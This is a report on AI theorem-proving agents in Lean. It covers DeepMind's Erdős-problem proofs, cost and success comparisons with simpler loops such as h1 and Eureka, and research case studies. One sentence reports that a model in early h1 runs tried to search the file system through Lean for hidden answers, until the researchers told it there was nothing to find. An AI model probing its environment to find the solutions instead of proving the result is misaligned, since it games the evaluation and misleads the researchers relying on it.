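The new proof is simpler and gives better numerical bounds. If the edges between 17 vertices are coloured with three colours, some triangle has all its edges the same colour. The 136 points that come from these edges therefore need at least four parts. Putterman and colleagues show that k points of this kind can need at least on the order of log k/log log k parts, and that on the order of log k parts are always enough. The exact growth rate is an open question.

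### How new and how deep the mathematics is

The main tools in all nine proofs were available long before the agent used them:

| Statement | Main tools |
|---|---|
| 12(i) | Separated blocks, Chinese Remainder Theorem, base-3 digits |
| 12(ii) | Separated blocks, Chinese Remainder Theorem, Behrend's construction |
| 26 (variant) | Separated blocks, Chinese Remainder Theorem |
| 125 | Splitting digits, Dirichlet's approximation theorem |
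| 138 (variant) | Greedy colouring |
| 152 | Counting neighbours in two ways |
| 741(i) | Separated blocks |
| 741(ii) | A set with one isolated member in each wide gap |
| 846 | A map from edges to points, Ramsey's theorem |

Seven of the nine proofs, all except those for problems 138 and 152, use numbers or scales that grow so fast that each stage of the construction is almost independent of the earlier ones. This is a standard way to build counterexamples, and it suits formal proof because the estimates can be crude. In problem 26, for example, the agent had to keep the share of multiples below 75%, and its construction keeps the share below 34%.

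Problem 741(ii) shows how effective the strategy can be. The agent needed a set A that can't be split into two parts whose sets of sums both have bounded gaps. It started with all the whole numbers and removed wide ranges, leaving one number in each. For example, it removed every number from 55,000 to 110,002 except 100,000. If two numbers in A add up to 110,000, 110,001 or 110,002, the larger must come from this range, so it must be 100,000. When A is split, the part without 100,000 therefore can't produce any of these three sums. Later ranges create longer and longer gaps in the same way, so the sums from at least one part have unbounded gaps.

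The proof for problem 152 is more intricate. By comparing how often the sums and differences of a Sidon set with n members are one, two or three apart, the agent derived the inequality

```
16 × (isolated sums) + 100n + 16 ≥ n²
```

This guarantees an isolated sum only when the set has at least 101 members. For very large sets, it guarantees that at least about an eighth of all the sums are isolated. Each step is elementary, but the proof required finding several inequalities whose unwanted terms cancel when combined.

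The two OEIS proofs that the team wrote out in prose also rely on established methods. One uses nineteenth-century theorems by Kummer and Lucas on the remainders of binomial coefficients. It combines them with row operations on a matrix to show that certain determinants are divisible by high powers of 3 and 4.

Most of these proofs combine existing tools in a new way, and the answers to problems 12, 26 and 846 were close to earlier work. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention no comparable precedent for problems 125 and 138, so the proofs of these two are probably better examples of original arguments, although both are short.

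Korbonits calls the mathematics in the DeepMind paper "shallower (for now)" than OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and the comparison is fair. The OpenAI proof uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, advanced algebra that Mathlib doesn't adequately cover. None of the nine Erdős proofs connects distant fields in this way or introduces a concept that other mathematicians are likely to adopt. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that even most Erdős problems are beyond their agents, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory".

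Agent D had to write every step in Lean, using Mathlib's definitions, within a limited number of episodes, so it was most likely to succeed on problems with short, elementary solutions. The nine proofs therefore can't show how deep an argument the language model could find by other means. Even a short proof can be hard to find, though, and the agent had no information beforehand about which of the 353 statements had one.

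According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that using Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from proofs, because people can't always follow a proof that Lean can check. That criticism hardly applies to the Erdős results, since the team translated all nine proofs into prose. Bloom could generalize the argument for problem 138 because it was easy to see why it worked. The criticism applies more to the OEIS results, because most of those proofs are available only as Lean code.

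## Experiments comparing simple and complex agents

DeepMind used agent D for both large runs, so those runs can't show whether D needed evolutionary search or AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen D because it did well on competition problems, and simpler loops were still weak on those problems when the team planned the work. After the Erdős run, they tried all four agents on the nine statements that D had settled. Agent A, which only edits a Lean file and reads the compiler's messages, also solved all nine.

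Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's performance surprising. 张 (2026) reports the same finding from the *Science* version of the paper in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. But agent A needed more computing power on the harder problems.

### How the comparison worked

The subagents of C and D work from a shared database, so the team had to run them together. It attempted each problem ten times with each of these agents, using ten subagents per attempt.

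For A and B, the team made 100 attempts at each problem with a single subagent. These subagents share nothing, so ten separate attempts are equivalent to one attempt with ten subagents, provided that all ten stop when one finds a proof. The team could therefore group the attempts afterwards and calculate how well 1, 3, 6 or 10 subagents would have done. A group succeeds if any of its attempts found a proof, and its cost is the total its attempts had spent by the time of the first proof.

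Here is an example with invented numbers. Nine attempts at a problem each cost $10 an hour, and an attempt without a proof stops after 20 hours. In groups of three, they could turn out like this:

| Group | Results of the three attempts | First proof | Cost of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof after 5 hours, proof after 10 hours, no proof | 5 hours | 3 × 5 × $10 = $150 |
| 2 | Proof after 15 hours, no proof, no proof | 15 hours | 3 × 15 × $10 = $450 |
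| 3 | No proofs | None | Not counted |

Two of the three groups succeed, which gives a success rate of 67% and an average cost of $300. Counted as single attempts, three of the nine succeed, at $50, $100 and $150, which gives a success rate of 33% and an average cost of $100.

These averages leave out the money spent on failures. Group 3 cost $600 and produced no proof. With failures included, the three groups cost $1,200 for two proofs, or $600 per proof, and the nine single attempts would have cost $1,500 for three proofs, or $500 per proof. By DeepMind's measure, a proof from the single attempts costs a third as much as one from the groups, but with failures included it costs only one sixth less.

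### Where the full-featured agent did better

The main comparison covers six of the nine statements: 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152. On problems 125 and 138, D's successes cost a fifth to a half as much as those of A and B, and D found proofs much faster. On the remaining problems, D was about half as cost-efficient. Adding AlphaProof without evolutionary search made less difference. B was more efficient than A on 12(ii) and 125, and the two performed about equally well on the other four problems.

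Moalla and colleagues, who built the later system h1, collected DeepMind's published success rates for these six problems. On problem 125, D succeeded in 50% of its attempts, compared with 10% of the simple agent A's groups of ten, which used the same number of subagents. On the other five problems, D averaged 76%, while the published figures imply about 96% for A's groups of ten.

The published costs exclude failures, so they probably understate D's advantage on problem 125. At these rates, agent A would need about ten groups of ten subagents to get one proof of that problem, and D would need about two attempts. On the other five problems, the published costs probably make D look better than it was, because it failed more often than A did.

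AlphaProof may explain part of agent D's success on problem 125, since it proved all but one of the open goals on the first try in the published episode. Agent B's better efficiency on this problem fits that explanation. But D, which has the shared database that B lacks, did better still, so the database probably helped too.

The team also ran D with fewer subagents. When D had only one subagent, which still picked its sketches from the database instead of continuing from its latest file, it did worse than the basic agent. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that choosing among stored sketches helps only when several subagents use the database to coordinate. Three or six subagents were more efficient than ten on the easier problems, but they did not beat ten on the hardest ones.

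### What the searches cost

The dollar figures are based on list prices for the language models. Providers charge for *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Moalla and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million tokens of input that the provider has recently processed and stored, and $12 per million tokens of output. At those prices, $300 would buy 25 million tokens of output, including the model's reasoning. In a real search, the model also rereads its own conversation at every step, which is charged mostly at the $0.20 rate.

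Costs varied widely between problems and between attempts at the same problem. For 741(ii), the average costs in DeepMind's plot are all below $25, while the plot for 12(i) extends to $1,400. Tsoukalas and colleagues single out 12(ii) and 152 for the large differences between successful runs of the same agent. Someone who budgets only the average cost of a proof could therefore easily run out of money before finding one.

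The plotted costs for agents B and D leave out AlphaProof. It used about 27.5 hours on Google's own AI chips for each problem, which the team prices at $60. That would add about 19% to D's five-problem average of $317. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that including it would not change the comparison beyond the margin of error. The cheapest problems probably needed much less than the $60 average.

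DeepMind also priced every request at the rate for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Google charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output on longer prompts. If some prompts exceeded the limit, the published costs are too low.

### Smaller models and AlphaProof on its own

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of agent. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and agent B with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each combination had 100 attempts at every problem and a 24-hour time limit, half the limit in the main comparison. None solved any of the nine problems.

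In h1, Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 69 of 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. But it solved none of the nine Erdős problems, even with AlphaProof available, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine using only an editing tool and feedback from Lean.

AlphaProof alone also solved none, although the team gave it about 64 hours of chip time per problem, more than twice what it used inside the agents. This test used only AlphaProof's lower-compute mode, without the extra training it had on each problem at the 2024 Olympiad. The result still shows that AlphaProof's search could not replace Gemini's planning at this budget.

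### Limits of DeepMind's comparison

The nine problems were chosen because D had solved them, so the comparison excluded any that A could solve but D had missed. Nobody has reported running A on the other 344 statements. The comparison therefore can't show how many problems A would have solved in a large run of its own. A would probably have missed problem 125 in a run with ten subagents and one attempt at each problem.

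Agent D might also have missed problem 125 in the large run. If its true success rate on that problem was near 50%, the 344 failures may include others that it had a similar chance of solving. The conditions differed, since the large run allowed 3,000 episodes per problem and the comparison had a 48-hour limit.

The number of attempts was also small. D's five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 24% and 76%. A's one success in ten groups is compatible with a rate between about 2% and 40%. If both agents had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in D's favour would occur by chance about 7% of the time. DeepMind ran too few attempts with C and D to estimate how much their average costs would vary if it repeated the experiment.

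Outsiders can reconstruct agent A fairly closely because the preprint contains its full prompt and pseudocode. They can't rebuild agent D because the preprint gives only a shortened version of its prompt, and they would also need AlphaProof. Later researchers have therefore compared their systems with DeepMind's published figures instead of running D.

### A stronger simple loop on the same problems

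Moalla and colleagues made the closest outside comparison in October 2026. Their system, h1, adds search and testing tools to agent A's basic loop. Its prompt advises the model to break complex problems into lemmas, but the program doesn't enforce this and keeps no collection of competing sketches. h1 made 16 attempts at each of the six statements from DeepMind's main comparison, again using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

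The researchers reconstructed the tasks from DeepMind's public files, removing the proofs and hiding the answers the agent was supposed to find. The computers had no internet access and no copies of the solutions. In some early runs, the model tried to search the file system through Lean, so the researchers told it in the prompt that there was nothing to find.

On five of the six problems, h1 had a slightly higher success rate than D at less than half the cost:

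| System | Success rate on five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Agent A, groups of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| Agent D, ten subagents | 76% | $317 |

The success rates correspond to 66 of 80 attempts for h1 and 38 of 50 for D, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost is much larger. D's cost is also understated relative to h1's, because it leaves out AlphaProof and because DeepMind ignored the higher prices for long prompts, which Moalla and colleagues counted.

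When Moalla and colleagues included failed attempts, h1's average cost on these five problems rose only from $121 to $138 per attempt. They could not do the same calculation for DeepMind's agents because the preprint doesn't report the costs of failed attempts.

### Why problem 125 is missing from the cost comparison

All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended in unrecoverable Lean timeouts. Moalla and colleagues left the problem out because there were no successful attempts whose cost they could average. D had its clearest advantage over A on this problem, so the figures for the other five favour simple loops.

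They did include the failures in a separate comparison of success rates on all six problems:

| Attempts in each group | h1 | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 36% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% |
| 6 | 83% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% |

Agent D's success rate was 72% with ten subagents, so one attempt with h1 was almost as successful on average, even though attempts with h1 never solved problem 125. Without solving that problem, h1 could reach at most 83%, by solving the other five every time.

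The timeouts leave open whether h1 could prove problem 125 with a more robust connection to Lean. Moalla and colleagues attribute the failures to the interface rather than the simple loop, which is plausible, but they have not confirmed it with a successful run. So far, D has been more dependable than h1 on this problem.

h1 may also suit these problems unusually well, because Moalla and colleagues used the same six to compare versions of its prompts. With a limit of $150 per attempt, a single attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. The detailed prompts tell the model not to treat a problem being open as a reason to give up, and they forbid the model that writes the summaries from endorsing a decision to give up for that reason. A test on fresh open problems would show how much of this advantage carries over.

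### Simple agents can differ as much as complex ones

Agent A and h1 are both simple loops that use the same language model, but on six problems, a single attempt succeeded 36% of the time with A and 69% of the time with h1. Some of D's advantage over A may therefore come from weaknesses in A that are unrelated to evolutionary search.

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple loop, on 100 problems from the Putnam competition. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase has the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 lets it make small edits to an existing file. In AxProverBase, 42% of failed compilations stopped at an attempt to load a library file that didn't exist. This can't happen in h1, which loads all of Mathlib at the start.

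Without the tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Adding back any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss, so the model mainly needed some way to look things up, which Agent A doesn't have.

Conversation length also mattered. h1 solved 50 of the 100 problems when it started a new conversation after every step, 72 when it did so after every ten steps, and 60 after every 200. Starting over too often discards the stored text that lets the model reread a conversation efficiently. Very long conversations can still be reread efficiently, but the model seems to use them less well.

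Another experiment compared one long search with several shorter ones. On the five Erdős problems, single h1 attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $138 including failures. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. But groups reached higher success rates when the budget was larger, and the best balance varied between problems. A model that continues for long enough can abandon a bad plan by itself, but it may never do so, and running separate attempts reduces that risk.

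### Eureka and the competition benchmarks

In November 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported similar success with a model that anyone can download. Their public service, Eureka, runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without extra training in Lean. The model edits a file, tests steps in Lean and searches Mathlib. It can also choose to launch up to eight helpers. If a run ends without a proof, a new conversation continues from the saved file and notes.

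Eureka proved 1,896 of 2,012 entries (94.2%) in eight collections, with Comparator checking every accepted proof:

| Collection | Contents | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Undergraduate competition problems | 670 of 672 |
| Putnam 2025 | Problems from one year, also in PutnamBench | 12 of 12 |
| IMO 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 |
| IMO 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 |
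| StochBench | Graduate-level probability | 354 of 450 |
| VERINA | Proofs that programs are correct | 188 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri | Writing programs and proving them correct | 77 of 77 |
| NTP4VC | Conditions from program verification | 585 of 600 |

Eureka's cost on PutnamBench would have averaged $0.17 per problem, including failures, at DeepSeek's cheapest list prices. The researchers ran the model on a university supercomputer and calculated this figure from the tokens it used. About 97% of the tokens in successful searches were stored text that the model reread, but this text accounted for only a fifth of the cost. If rereading it had cost ten times as much, the average would have been $0.45.

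Restarts raised the overall success rate from 83.4% to 94.2%. They helped most on the 24 Olympiad and Putnam 2025 problems, where the first recorded run solved 5 and later runs raised the total to 22. Restarting from a saved file is essentially what a subagent in agent A does between episodes.

None of the eight collections consists of open problems. Eureka's prompt includes an assurance that the statement is provable and an instruction to continue until the model finds a proof. That assurance is true and useful for a competition problem, but nobody can give it for an open conjecture, which may be false. The benchmark results show that a cheap, fairly simple agent can handle difficult known mathematics, but not that it could have found the nine Erdős proofs.

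A better search may not make up for definitions missing from Mathlib. In StochBench, Eureka proved 111 of the 114 statements that used existing or supplied definitions, but only 243 of the 336 that instead assumed properties of objects missing from Mathlib. Ganguly and colleagues think the missing definitions explain most of this gap. Complex agents would face the same obstacle unless they built the missing parts of the library themselves.

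### Is the advantage of complex agents shrinking?

Tsoukalas and colleagues expect that D's advantage on the hardest problems "may diminish" as language models improve. Testing this directly would require running A and D with a newer model on open problems that neither had attempted. No one has published such a test, and outsiders can't run one. The available evidence comes from other complex agents and from simple agents with newer models.

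Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with more elaborate systems on 707 problems and found only two that a rival solved and h1 could not solve with the same model. These were Erdős problem 125 and a theorem in group theory. The system MerLean proved the theorem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by dividing the work into a tree of 32 parts. Eleven attempts with h1 using the same model failed, at a total cost of about $6,000. When the researchers switched h1 to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved the theorem without a prescribed division of the work. This fits DeepMind's forecast, but it is only one theorem, and MerLean might also have improved with the newer model.

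Extra structure can even make a strong model less effective. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) compares three ways of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a low reasoning setting. Unaided, the model solved 96 tasks for $157. It solved 86 for $2,011 with Numina-Lean-Agent, which lets it consult other models, and 100 for $350 with the new FORALL-LEAN-AGENT.

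The same experiments show that a well-designed agent can still help a recent model. FORALL-LEAN-AGENT raised the number of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved from 93 to 100 and reduced the total cost from $69 to $62. With Claude Opus 5, the number of solved tasks stayed at 100, but the cost fell from $135 to $111. The benefit depended on the model and its settings, so these results do not establish a general rule that newer models need less structure.

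Competition problems are also becoming a poor test of the forecast. When several systems solve nearly all of PutnamBench, the benchmark can still compare their costs but can hardly show which system can solve more. Open problems leave more room for differences. In addition to the six Erdős statements, Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. One result was that the van der Waerden number W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ, a much stronger lower bound than the one from agent D's proof for problem 138. The simple loop was enough for this proof, but D has not been run on the same problem with the same model.

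Adamczewski found a similar result on the OEIS conjectures, where simple agents with newer models settled more than D had. But when Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 harder Erdős problems that Bloom had selected, the best model solved only two. Neither experiment tested D with a newer model, so D's extra components might still have helped.

The largest AI projects in mathematics suggest that coordination between agents may still be useful, even if DeepMind's version of it is not. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Their system works on a single file and cannot divide such a project. They propose adding parallel agents that communicate freely, without a fixed hierarchy or a prescribed search method.

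## Case studies from working mathematics

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried agent D on current research problems in optimization, algebraic geometry, additive combinatorics, graph theory and quantum optics. People chose these problems and did much of the work around the proofs. For instance, Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems, checked the agent's solutions and helped write readable versions of them, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

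These projects are better evidence of how useful the agent is to experts than the large runs are, but they can't provide a success rate, because the team selected the problems and gives the number attempted only for algebraic geometry. Nobody had the same experts work on the same problems without the agent, so it is unclear how much time the agent saved them.

### Optimization: finding a schedule and its proof together

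In a *min-max problem*, one player chooses x to make a quantity L(x, y) small, while an opponent chooses y to make it large. At a solution, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Such problems come up in game theory and in training machine-learning models to withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

The obvious method is *gradient descent-ascent*, which at each step moves x a little in the direction that lowers L and y a little in the direction that raises L. This can fail even on simple problems. For L = xy, the solution is x = y = 0, but every step of size 0.1 increases the distance from it by about 0.5%. After 100 steps, the point is 64% further from the solution than at the start.

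*Anchored* gradient descent-ascent adds a pull back towards the starting point:

```
new x = x − α × (slope of L in x) + β × (starting x − x)
new y = y + α × (slope of L in y) + β × (starting y − y)
```

Here α is the step size and β is the strength of the pull. Both shrink as the number of steps t grows, and their formulas are the algorithm's *schedule*.

The usual measure of error is the squared gradient, which is the sum of the squares of all the slopes. For these problems, it is zero exactly at a solution. In 2019, Ryu, Yuan and Yin proved that it falls at least as fast as 1/t^(2−2p), up to a constant factor. The number p is part of their schedule and must be strictly between 1/2 and 1, so the guaranteed rate can approach 1/t but not reach it.

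The agent proved that 1/t is achievable, as Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, report. The team had put the schedule between EVOLVE-VALUE markers, and the agent found this one along with the proof:

```
α = 1 / (K × √(t + γ))        β = γ / (t + γ)
```

K is a limit on how quickly the slopes of L can change, and γ is any fixed number from 2 upwards. Without the constant factors, the rates compare as follows:

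| Schedule | Rate | At t = 100 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, p = 0.75 | 1/t^0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Earlier, p = 0.6 | 1/t^0.8 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| Earlier, p = 0.51 | 1/t^0.98 | 0.011 | 0.00012 |
| The agent's | 1/t | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The rate depends on the ratio of β to α. Once the point has almost stopped moving, the gradient step and the pull nearly cancel, so the gradient is about β/α times the distance from the start. With the agent's schedule, the square of β/α falls like 1/t.

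Tsoukalas and colleagues call this schedule "novel", but the 2019 formulas give the same powers of t for p = 1/2, the endpoint that the earlier proof did not cover. Proving that the schedule works was probably harder than finding it.

Ryu, Yuan and Yin had treated the algorithm as a continuous motion, whereas the agent's proof works with its individual steps. The proof first shows that the squared distance to a solution never exceeds 12 times its initial value, then bounds the length of each step by a constant divided by t + γ. Rearranging the update formula expresses the gradient in terms of the step length and the distance from the start, and both contributions to the gradient's square are small enough to give the 1/t rate.

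For γ = 2, the constant in this guarantee is about 35,000 times K² × (initial distance)², a limit that the squared gradient already satisfies at the start. The guarantee therefore improves on that limit only after about 35,000 steps. The algorithm can do much better. For L = xy, if it starts at distance 1 from the solution, it reaches a squared gradient of about 4/t after t steps, which is 0.04 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 10,000.

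In the same month, Yale researchers Cai and Zheng (2026) extended the proof to problems with constraints, such as a requirement that choices stay within a fixed region, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*. Ryu, Yuan and Yin had suggested this as future work. Cai and Zheng kept the agent's schedule and the three stages of its proof. They also proved by hand a slightly weaker form of an inequality whose full derivation Surina and colleagues had left to the Lean file. This is good evidence that specialists could follow the argument and found it worth using.

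Other algorithms are faster. Cai and Zheng point out that methods combining anchoring with a look-ahead step achieve the best possible rate for the squared gradient, 1/t². Some of these methods calculate the gradient more than once per step. Surina and colleagues' algorithm calculates it only once, which they consider an advantage when gradients are noisy, as they often are in machine learning. But their theorem assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't establish that advantage.

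### Algebraic geometry: counting divisors

The team gave agent D eight problems in algebraic geometry, ranging from textbook-style exercises to open questions. It solved two of the four open questions. One of the two it solved, on *pure O-sequences*, had been open for about fifteen years.

To build such a sequence, take some products of variables with the same total degree, such as x²y and yz², and list everything that divides at least one of them:

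| Degree | Divisors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 |
| 2 | x², xy, yz, z² | 4 |
| 3 | x²y, yz² | 2 |

The counts 1, 3, 4, 2 form a pure O-sequence. Its *codimension* is 3 because there are three variables, and its *type* is 2 because it comes from two products. A sequence is *log-concave* if the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. This one is, since 3² is more than 1 × 4 and 4² is more than 3 × 2. Some pure O-sequences are not log-concave, and codimension 3 with type 2 was the main case mathematicians had not settled.

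The agent proved that every sequence in this case is log-concave. The proof splits the count into two parts. In the example, the divisors of x²y contribute 1, 2, 2, 1. The divisors still to count are z, yz, z² and yz². Dividing each of them by z gives 1, y, z and yz, which are exactly the divisors of yz. They therefore contribute 1, 2, 1, moved up by one degree:

```
divisors of x²y:        1  2  2  1
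remaining divisors:     0  1  2  1
total:                  1  3  4  2
```

The same split works for any two products of equal degree in three variables. Each part has an exact formula, which limits how sharply the total can bend upwards. Log-concavity could fail only where the total bends upwards, and the proof rules out such a failure in five cases.

The sequences describe certain algebraic structures, so the problem belongs to algebraic geometry. But the proof uses only triples of whole numbers, the exponents of x, y and z. That probably made the problem much better suited to Lean than most open questions in the field, so this success is little evidence of how the agent would do on problems that require the field's more elaborate definitions.

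### Green's problem 57: answering the intended question

Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is to determine whether two classes of functions are the same. The functions in both classes have a kind of quadratic structure and assign a complex number to each element of an abelian group, a set with an addition that follows the usual rules.

The agent had settled the real-valued version without help, but it could not immediately solve the complex-valued one Green had intended. A numerical calculation suggested a counterexample on the group of remainders after division by 3, where a function has only three values. The evidence was a *separating functional*, here a weighted sum of the three values that stays within some limit for every function in one class but exceeds it for a function in the other.

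The calculation used rounded numbers, so it could not prove that the limit was exceeded. The team wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved it, which showed that the two classes are different.

The agent had much more guidance here than on the Erdős problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues write only that it "helped resolve" the question. Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev were preparing a paper on the result in May 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

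### Two projects in graph theory

In 1996, a program called Graffiti, which generates conjectures, proposed a lower bound on the largest possible number of leaves in a *spanning tree* of a connected graph. A spanning tree keeps just enough edges to connect all the vertices, and its leaves are the vertices with only one edge left. The bound depends on the size of the largest group of each vertex's neighbours in which no two are joined. If the average of these sizes is ℓ, the conjecture is that some spanning tree has at least 2(ℓ − 1) leaves.

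In a ring of five vertices, for example, every vertex has two neighbours that are not joined to each other, so ℓ is 2 and the conjectured minimum is two leaves. Removing any edge from the ring leaves a path with exactly two leaves, so no stronger bound holds for all graphs.

The agent proved the conjecture. Its proof fixes one of these largest groups for each vertex and counts how many groups each vertex belongs to. Two joined vertices u and v are never in the same group, so their counts add up to at most the number of vertices adjacent to u or v. A spanning tree grown outwards from the edge between them has at least that many leaves, minus two, which bounds the average count for every joined pair. The proof then spreads the excess from vertices with high counts over their neighbours, which gives the same bound for the whole graph.

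The other project concerned the *graph reconstruction conjecture*, one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics. Suppose someone makes a card for each vertex of a graph, showing the graph with only that vertex removed and no labels. The conjecture is that these cards determine the original graph if it has at least three vertices.

Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the researchers formulate two variants for *bipartite* graphs, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups. The agent proved one of them, but the proved variant is far weaker than the original conjecture. It assumes that the graph stays connected after any one vertex is removed, and that each vertex can be identified by its number of neighbours and how many neighbours each of those has. Its cards also keep the removed vertex as an isolated point. These conditions make it much easier to match vertices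 between cards.

The researchers also proposed an algorithm for full reconstruction, but the agent did not prove that it works. A paper on the project was still in preparation in May.

### Quantum optics with Mario Krenn

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen contributed a question he and colleagues had raised in 2017. In a *Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state*, N photons are linked so that measurement always finds all of them in the same one of D possible modes. The question is which of these states a laboratory can make with standard optical components and sources that emit photons in pairs, without additional photons.

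Krenn and colleagues had translated this into a problem about graphs. Each vertex is the path of one photon, and each edge is a photon pair that a source could emit. An edge has a colour at each end for the photon's mode, and a complex number as its weight. A set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once is one way to detect a photon in every path. Each set contributes the product of its edges' weights, and contributions from sets that produce the same pattern of vertex colours add up or cancel. The graph produces a GHZ state if the total is 1 for every pattern with only one colour and 0 for every pattern with more than one.

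Four vertices can be split into pairs in three ways. Giving each of these pairings its own colour produces a state with D = 3. A fourth colour would have to share a pairing with another colour, which would create mixed patterns that other contributions must cancel.

In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had settled several cases, including N = D = 4, 6 and 10. The paper on this work, *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It presents the agent's proof that no such graph exists when N = D, for any even N from 4 upwards. Krenn, Firsching and colleagues extend the result to all larger D by deleting every edge that has a particular colour, which turns a state with D modes into one with D − 1. Repeating this would reduce any state with more than N modes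 to one with exactly N.

The agent's proof relies on the fact that the photon in one chosen path has only N − 1 possible partners, while there are N colours. The extra colour makes it possible to design a measurement with an outcome that can occur for the GHZ state but not for any state made from pairs. Krenn and colleagues worked out this physical meaning from the formal proof, whose mathematics they call "surprisingly simple".

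The theorem was the first to cover every even N without restricting the weights, although a computer-algebra proof had settled the case of four photons in 2023. In July, Kenta Kitamura used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove a stronger result, that D can be at most N − 2 for six or more photons. In September, Rishi Rajasekaran used Codex and Claude to prove the full conjecture, under which D = 2 is the only possibility for six or more photons.

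Other researchers might therefore have proved the agent's theorem within months without AlphaProof Nexus, but this is uncertain because the agent's proof was already public and Rajasekaran's proof uses a related idea. Krenn and colleagues do not know of anyone who understands the September proof yet, so the earlier proof remains the better explanation of why these states are impossible.

The limit applies only to sources that emit photons in pairs. Krenn and colleagues ask what sources of three or more photons could produce, and *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (2026) studies such sources.

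### What collaborators learned from failed attempts

According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, even attempts that did not lead to a proof helped the mathematicians who worked with the agents understand a problem better. Lean had already checked the other steps, so the mathematicians could concentrate on the gaps. In the clearest example, the graph reconstruction algorithm, the agent could not prove the full statement, but its sketches clarified the problem's structure and led the researchers to simpler versions of the conjectures that AlphaEvolve had suggested.

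The system's developers report this testimony, but they don't attribute it to particular collaborators or say how often failed attempts helped. The two collaborators they name in connection with the research, Bérczi and Krenn, have both written papers with the developers.

Krenn and colleagues report that people translated the physics into mathematics and stated the problem in Lean, the agent found a proof, and people then worked out what it meant. They expect many more results in physics to come about this way.

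The failed Erdős searches are a reason not to expect too much from incomplete proofs. Many of the best sketches from these searches left the whole difficulty of the problem in one unproved lemma or relied on invented theorems. Lean marks such gaps but doesn't show whether filling them would be easier than solving the original problem, so failed attempts are probably most useful to people who already know the problem well.

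## How experts judged the paper, and the disputes around it

Lean can confirm a proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem matters. Most outside experts commented on AlphaProof Nexus in October 2026, when Science published the paper. By then, other companies' systems had proved much more famous results, and mathematicians were arguing about how those companies had behaved. DeepMind's own work came before most of this:

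| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | DeepMind starts from the Erdős statements then open in Formal Conjectures |
| 20 May | OpenAI announces its disproof of the unit distance conjecture |
| 21 May | DeepMind's preprint appears |
| June | Sixteen researchers publish the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics |
| 1 August | OpenAI publishes results on ten research problems |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof, which leads to a quarrel over credit |
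| 11 September | 25 winners of the Fields Medal criticize the AI companies |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts |
| 7 October | OpenAI withdraws three of them |
| 8 October | Science publishes the AlphaProof Nexus paper |
| 20 November | Mathematicians working with AI release proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and a stronger Navier–Stokes result |

### Reactions to the paper

According to 张, a commentary in the same issue of Science concluded that the age of AI in research-level mathematics had arrived. The DeepMind results support this, since they include answers to questions that specialists had failed to solve. But few readers still needed convincing in October, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come out a month earlier.

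Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zürich was more reserved. In the comments by Schmitt and colleagues, he stresses that he is not an expert in the relevant areas and reports how other mathematicians seemed to react. They seemed to see some of the solutions as real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer. Others seemed to them only partial, or paralleled published work that nobody had recognized as a way to solve the problem. The proofs fit this description, since the result for problem 138 leaves Erdős's main question open and earlier work came close to answering problems 12 and 846. Schmitt calls the paper an interesting data point for May 2026, but considers its results clearly less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year.

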